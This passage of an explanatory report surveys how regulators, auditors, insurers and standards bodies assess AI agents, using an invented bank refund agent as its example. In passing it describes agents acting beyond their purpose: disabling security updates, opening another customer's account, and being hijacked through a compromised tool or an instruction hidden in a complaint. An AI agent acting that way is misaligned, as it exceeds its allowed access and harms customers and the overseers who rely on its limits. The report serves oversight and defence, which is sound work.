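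The Nimrod crash is strong evidence that a bad safety case can do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise keep looking for hazards. But it is one failure, studied because an aircraft crashed, so it can't show how often safety cases mislead. Haddon-Cave still called them invaluable, but he wanted them shorter, written in-house and renamed "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of assuming safety.

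Independent challenge is the most common answer to confirmation bias, but the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser too. The bank can check that its challenger is reading the draft carefully by planting an error in it, such as citing a nine-minute drill to support the six-minute claim. OpenAI's dissent reports come from colleagues, but in November 2026 it also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine, for example, the claim that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will publish two reports, and that OpenAI may remove confidential information from them but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. thezvi objects that the assessors don't get the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

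Writing down defeaters forces authors to consider how they might be wrong, but it isn't enough by itself. BAE had recorded its open hazards, and its customer still signed off. The bank should state the number of unanswered defeaters on the first page and require a named person to accept each one before the agent goes live.

Publishing a safety case lets people outside the organisation find mistakes in it. Feakins and colleagues could identify the missing argument about cyberattacks because AISI's researchers had published their template. A bank can't publish everything, since a fraudster who knew about the £1,500 cap would stay just below it. It could publish the claims and the kinds of evidence, and show the thresholds only to those who need to check them.

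## Satisfying regulators, auditors and insurers

Regulators, auditors and insurers may all need the thresholds that the bank leaves out of its published safety case, but for different reasons. A bank supervisor wants to know whether the bank can control its agent. A conduct regulator wants to know how the bank treats its customers, and an insurer wants to know how much it might have to pay.

The bank also has to know which demands it must meet. Some are law, and others are guidance that a supervisor may ask about but nobody can enforce directly. A voluntary standard becomes binding if the bank signs a contract that requires it.

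### The cyber agencies and low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026 as general guidance, not legal advice. They sort the dangers into five groups:

- **Privilege:** the agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the system is set up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only when the agent starts.
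- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted, such as turning off security updates to keep a server running.
- **Structure:** a fault in one component spreads to the agents and tools connected to it.
- **Accountability:** several agents approve a payment together, and nobody can work out which of them made the mistake.

One of their hypothetical cases resembles the invented refund agent. A company has a support agent that looks up customers' accounts, and connects it to an outside scheduling tool without properly reviewing the tool's privileges. An attacker takes over the tool. The agent keeps relying on old permission checks, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The refund agent's short-lived tokens would make old permissions much less useful to an attacker, but the bank would still have to vet every tool it connects.

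The agencies' most controversial advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent doesn't qualify, because it reads private financial records and moves money. One objection is that this advice rules out most of the uses that would justify buying an agent. The bank could limit its agent to explaining the refund rules, but a chatbot can already do that. Clerks could check every refund, but this would take 67 hours of work a day, and the agent would still be reading private records.

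The agencies are inconsistent about limiting agents to low-risk tasks. They also recommend temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and human approval plus agreement between several agents for high-stakes ones. An organisation that kept to the limit would need neither. Their conclusion gives a more practical rule, which is to *begin* with low-risk tasks and deploy agents incrementally. A bank that moves beyond low-risk tasks should record what it expects to gain, how much it could lose and who accepted the risk.

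There is still a serious argument for the strict version. The agencies warn that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agents' security. If nobody can tell whether an agent is secure, the safest course is to give it nothing important to do. This argument is much stronger for an agent that can run any program or use any website than for the refund agent, whose most important limits are in ordinary software that the bank can test.

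The agencies also suggest looking for solutions that don't need an agent. If a fault at one card processor caused half of the bank's 2,000 daily complaints, getting the processor to fix it would remove 1,000 refunds a day, along with the risk of paying them wrongly.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance. IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, released the current version, 1.5, of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 20 May, drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies. In it, IMDA asks organisations to limit risks before deployment, make people accountable, use technical controls, and tell users what they need to know.

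IMDA separates factors that make a mistake more harmful, such as sensitive data and irreversible actions, from factors that make one more likely, such as autonomy and complicated tasks. The refund agent is fairly unlikely to make a mistake because its task is short and hardly varies, but its mistakes could do considerable harm because it pays out £120,000 a day. More testing would give a more precise estimate of how often it makes mistakes, but only a limit such as the spending cap reduces how much money a run of mistakes can lose.

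Version 1.5 adds advice to monitor how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If the bank's reviewer took eight seconds over each large refund instead of the planned two minutes, managers should investigate. A low rate of refusals is harder to interpret, so the bank still needs its planted cases.

One of the framework's company examples is Dayos, which sells automation software and uses an agent for its own IT requests. Dayos sorts the requests by severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves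 $121,000 a year in licence fees.

Dayos's tiers resemble the refund agent's, but it classes password resets as fully reversible, which is questionable. Dayos can change a password back, but it can't undo what an intruder did with the account in the meantime, and the audit might not find the problem for two weeks. The saving in licence fees also doesn't show how often the agent was wrong.

IMDA's advice on OpenClaw, the open-source framework used in two of the studies of agent failures, is more cautious. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw unmodified in systems that handle financial transactions. It recommends that software, not the prompt, enforce human approval where possible, and that testers attempt forbidden actions before deployment, as the refund agent's scripted tests do.

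This framework has no certification scheme, so a supplier that claims to follow it has assessed itself, unless it can name someone else who checked.

### NIST's standards initiative

The United States has no official standard that an agent can pass. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, describes a programme to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST has since published ten voluntary design principles for agent identity.

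The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that such standards could later influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions, and sees a benefit in commenting early. For now, if a supplier advertises a "NIST-compliant agent", the bank should ask which NIST document and version the supplier means, and who checked the agent's compliance.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but its main duties on logging and human oversight apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues note that credit scoring is one of them. Refunding disputed charges isn't on the list, so the refund agent probably falls outside these duties even if the bank has customers in the EU. That could change if the bank started using the agent's notes to judge who should get a loan. The bank should record how it classified the agent and review that decision whenever the agent gets a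 new use.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

From then on, a high-risk system must record events automatically. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. An organisation that uses such a system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. A bank should treat this period as a minimum, because customers may dispute a decision later. A bank that builds its own system may also count as its provider, which brings further duties, such as monitoring the system after release.

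Meeting these requirements is only limited evidence that a system is safe. For credit scoring, the law lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside body. A system can also have a working stop function and a trained overseer who still uses it too late. The bank should therefore keep running its stop drills, whether or not the Act applies.

### US bank supervisors

US banking guidance on model risk doesn't cover AI agents. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the guidance that banks had followed since 2011. OCC (2026) explained that the new version leaves out generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors won't criticise a bank for not following it. According to the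 Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is likely to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

This doesn't exempt agents from supervision. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* quotes a passage telling banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also concludes that agents remain subject to the general expectations for banks. However, if the refund agent consulted a statistical score of each customer's fraud risk, the guidance itself would cover the score but not the agent that acted on it.

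By October, the three regulators were asking about agents anyway, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times and based on unnamed sources. The regulators want to know what limits banks place on agents, how banks monitor and approve what agents do, whether banks can audit agents' decisions, and how they can shut agents down.

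On 4 November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for examiners. It applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026). It would therefore apply to a British bank only through a US subsidiary or branch of one of these kinds.

#### What examiners may look for

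OCC (2026) arranges 16 topics under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Its main principle is that controls should increase with the consequences of failure or misuse. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The bank therefore can't classify its refund agent as low-risk just because the agent makes the same eight calls every time.

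The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers, with the most critical in Tier 1. In Jones Day's summary, Tier 1 covers systems that have significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances, which clearly includes the refund agent. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the top tier as having *high* consumer or financial impact. A single £60 refund doesn't have that impact, but 2,000 a day could, and Greenberg Traurig lists payment agents among the uses that may get closer attention. The bank should assume the agent is in Tier 1. The OCC doesn't prescribe fixed controls for each tier, so the tier affects how closely examiners look more than what the bank must install.

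According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC suggests that a bank state an agent's purpose in terms that someone can test. For example, "resolves complaints efficiently" is too vague to test, but a bank could test whether an agent "refunds no more than the original charge, to the account it came from, and no more than £200 without a named person's approval".

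Examiners may also treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the refund agent opened another customer's account to check a merchant's name and then paid the right refund. The payment ledger would show nothing wrong, but the bank would have a failure to report and explain. This is a good rule, because a bank that judged its agent only by outcomes would not learn about the excess access until it caused a loss.

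Mayer Brown's sample contract terms are stricter than the refund agent's permissions. Under the terms, a customer service agent may answer questions and book appointments but may not waive fees, issue refunds or accept liability. The terms are only an illustration for agents that suppliers operate, and the OCC doesn't require them. A bank that wants a supplier's agent to pay refunds should replace the ban on refunds with a maximum amount and a list of conditions.

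Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) raises the question of whether human overseers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. On the morning when a processor's fault produces 1,000 large refund requests, the bank's reviewer might have enough information and authority but only 12 seconds to review each request. Steptoe adds that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with its model or prompts. The refund agent's safety case therefore lists which tests to repeat after each change.

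The bank also needs enough records to reconstruct important actions, and procedures for suspending the agent and reversing harm, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. If a supplier runs the agent, the contract should give the bank audit rights and notice of incidents and model changes. Without these, the bank might not learn about a new model until its monitors detect drift.

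#### How much the framework binds

The OCC created no new requirements and doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. The law firms, which sell this kind of advice, still tell banks to prepare. Their advice is reasonable because an examiner who has the framework will probably ask the questions in it, and can use existing powers if the answers reveal unsafe practices.

A smooth examination wouldn't show that the agent is safe, because examiners tailor their work to each bank and can't inspect every refund. The OCC also expects to revise its framework regularly. Mayer Brown describes the framework as the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator. A bank supervised by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC can use it as a guide, but can't assume that its own examiners will ask the same questions.

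### Britain, Singapore and Australia

Other supervisors rely heavily on rules that don't mention agents. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty is binding and requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The refund agent's safety case doesn't fully cover this duty, because it limits how much the bank wrongly pays out but not how many customers it wrongly refuses.

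A bank could meet its £5,000 limit by refusing every doubtful claim. To satisfy a conduct regulator, it also needs to measure wrongful refusals and delays and compare them across groups of customers. If its rules wrongly blocked 1% of valid claims, they would affect 20 customers a day. If most of those customers had short account histories, the bank would have a fairness problem that its loss figures would not show. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue more broadly that many financial duties depend on the institution's results, so a bank can't prove compliance by showing that each agent passed its own test.

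British banks also face questions about whether they could recover from an AI failure. Khaleej Times reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The bank could answer with records from its stop drills and evidence that clerks can handle urgent refunds while the agent is off.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore has non-binding principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. In November 2025 it consulted on broader AI risk guidelines that would also cover agents. Australia's prudential regulator has a binding standard on operational risk, CPS 230, which has been in force since July 2025. It requires banks to keep critical operations running through disruptions and to manage the risks from important suppliers. Such rules can apply to AI agents without mentioning them.

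### Certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for an organisation's AI management system. It includes requirements for policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and correcting problems. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

Certification makes it more likely that an agent has an owner and that someone investigates its failures, but it does not cover the safety of any particular agent. A bank could follow its documented process perfectly and still approve a badly written refund rule, then pay refunds to the gang with the new accounts. A buyer should read the scope on a supplier's certificate, since it may cover the office that develops the software but not the team that runs it.

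AIUC-1 is closer to what a buyer wants because it is a standard for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) developed it to cover areas such as security, reliability and data privacy. It combines a review of policies with technical tests that the supplier has to repeat at least quarterly. But the tests can't cover every way a customer might set up the agent. If the bank bought a certified agent and gave it a refund tool without a limit, the certificate wouldn't cover that tool. The supplier might also change the model several times between tests.

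AIUC also arranges insurance for agents. This could make its standard more rigorous, since whoever pays for losses has a reason to find faults before they cause any. But a company that sells certificates also gains from issuing them, so a buyer should ask who did the testing and who would pay for any losses.

### What makes an audit worth having

An auditor's independence depends on who chooses the scope as well as who pays. For example, OpenAI chose the single week that METR and Redwood Research reviewed after the Hugging Face attack. The bank's contract should let auditors choose the dates, follow a problem outside the agreed scope, and report unfavourable findings to the board without the agent's team editing them.

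Auditors who see only documents can learn only what the bank says it does. If they also have the agent's log, they can check whether the recorded refunds followed the rules, but a sample drawn from the log will miss any refund that isn't in it. They should therefore start from the payment ledger and look for each refund's matching log entry.

If the auditors pick 59 refunds at random from the ledger and find a proper record for each, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of refunds lack one. That still allows up to 100 refunds a day without a proper record. It would be better to have software compare all 60,000 refunds in a month with the log, and let the auditors judge whether the entries make sense. The auditors should also run their own stop drill and scripted attacks, since the bank might have chosen tests it knew it would pass.

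Competence is harder to judge. The bank needs both an accountant and a security tester, because an accountant who can match payments with records may not know how to hide an instruction in a complaint, and a security tester who does may not notice that a refund rule treats some customers unfairly. The bank could compare firms by giving each a test copy of the system with ten known faults, such as a goodwill credit that bypasses the spending cap, and counting how many each one finds.

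Governments have begun to address audits directly. Illinois has an audit law, SB 315, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a buyer identify an auditor, but registration isn't proof of skill. An audit of a model's developer also can't show whether the bank's own refund limits work.

Another approach is to place outside evaluators inside a developer, so they can follow its work over months instead of visiting once. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors are a step in this direction. But evaluators who stay that long may come to depend on the company's goodwill.

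In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a bank that wants to rely on one of its promises should write that promise into its contract with the supplier, where breaking it has consequences.

### Insurers

Insurance can pay for some of the remaining losses, but a bank shouldn't assume that its existing policies cover an agent. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) cites a report from Gallagher Re and MIT that found large gaps in standard policies. The report also found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though probably from a very small base, as few people used such products in 2021.

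Insurers leave some of the gaps in coverage deliberately. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An insurer that adds one can refuse a claim the policy would have covered the year before, so the bank should check the wording at every renewal.

Other gaps arise because insurers wrote the policies with people in mind. Liability insurance pays when someone else has a claim against the bank, such as a customer whose data the agent leaked. It generally won't replace the bank's own money after a wrongful refund. Crime insurance may cover theft by employees, but the agent isn't an employee, and an agent that follows a bad rule hasn't stolen anything.

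Insurers have also started selling cover designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up, launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market that can pay out when an AI product performs worse than it did at first. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. To claim under such a policy, the bank would need a trustworthy measurement of its agent's performance from before the policy began, and it couldn't claim for an agent that had always been 85% accurate.

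The details of an insurance policy can matter more than its coverage limit. In this invented example, the bank's policy pays for wrongful refunds only after the first £25,000 of losses from each event.

| Loss (invented example) | Total loss | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that the £1,500 cap stops | £1,500 | Nothing |
| A slow fault that the daily cap stops after 14 hours | £52,000 | £27,000 |
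| A gang that takes £2,900 a day for a year, counted as one event | About £1,058,000 | About £1,033,000, if the policy limit is high enough |
| The same gang, with each day counted as a separate event | About £1,058,000 | Nothing |

The last two rows differ only in how the policy defines an event. The bank should settle the definition before signing, because the gang is one of the main threats in its safety case.

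An insurer may also make cover conditional on certain controls, such as human approval above £200. If the bank raised that limit to £500 to shorten its queue and didn't tell the insurer, it might lose the cover when it needed it. The bank should therefore check the policy whenever it changes the agent.

In Britain, the Insurance Act 2015 requires a business to present its risks fairly when it applies for cover, so the bank can't describe its monitoring to the insurer as fully effective while telling its board that detection is the weakest part of the safety case. An insurer that later discovered the difference might be entitled to reduce or refuse payment. Being insured is very weak evidence of safety, since an insurer can cover a dangerous agent if the premium is high enough.

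### What developers disclose to customers

A bank that buys an agent depends on the developer for evidence about the parts it can't inspect, but developers publish little of it. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of what companies disclose, covered 30 agents and found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23.

These developers may have run tests without publishing them, so the figures don't show how many of the agents are unsafe. But a customer can't rely on tests it hasn't seen. The bank should ask for the results under a confidentiality agreement, and ask exactly which model, tools and settings the developer tested. A safety report on the underlying model is not enough, because a model that is harmless in a chatbot can be dangerous when it has access to payments.

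The bank's own customers need a simpler explanation. IMDA recommends telling users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what the users themselves are responsible for. The bank should tell Maya that an AI agent will handle her £60 complaint and read her account history, and explain how to reach a person if she disagrees with the result. It can do this without revealing the spending cap.

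### One set of evidence for everyone

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues see financial rules and agent frameworks moving towards similar demands for the ability to observe an agent, trace its actions, limit its autonomy and intervene. They don't claim that any law requires their design. If they are right about the trend, the bank can prepare most of its evidence once and select from it for each institution.

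| Institution | Main demand | Binding? | The refund agent's evidence (invented example) | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agencies | Low-risk tasks; approval for high-impact actions | No | Action tiers, permission tests and written reasons for going further | That the agent will resist a new attack |
| IMDA | Limited risks, accountable people and informed users | No | Named owner, planted-case results and notice to customers | That anyone outside the bank has checked |
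| EU | Logging and human oversight of high-risk uses | Yes, from December 2027, if the use is high-risk | Record of the agent's classification; logs and drills if needed | That the overseer will act in time |
| OCC | Controls that match the consequences | The framework isn't; existing banking rules are | Testable purpose, inventory entry and stop drills | That the refunds nobody examined were correct |
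| Financial Conduct Authority | Good outcomes for customers | Yes | Wrongful refusals and delays, by customer group | That the bank is safe from fraud |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | A working management system | Only by contract | Policies, internal audits and corrections | How often the agent makes mistakes |
| Insurer | A fair account of the risk, and any agreed controls | Yes, by contract and insurance law | Past losses, test results and a record of changes | That the agent is safe, or that the policy covers every loss |

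The bank should keep one dated master copy of the figures behind these answers. If the stop time in a drill rises from six minutes to nine, the safety case, the OCC's examiners and the insurer may all be relying on the old figure, and someone has to know which of them to update. The agent's owner is the natural person to do this, and a risk officer should check that bad results reach the same people as good ones.
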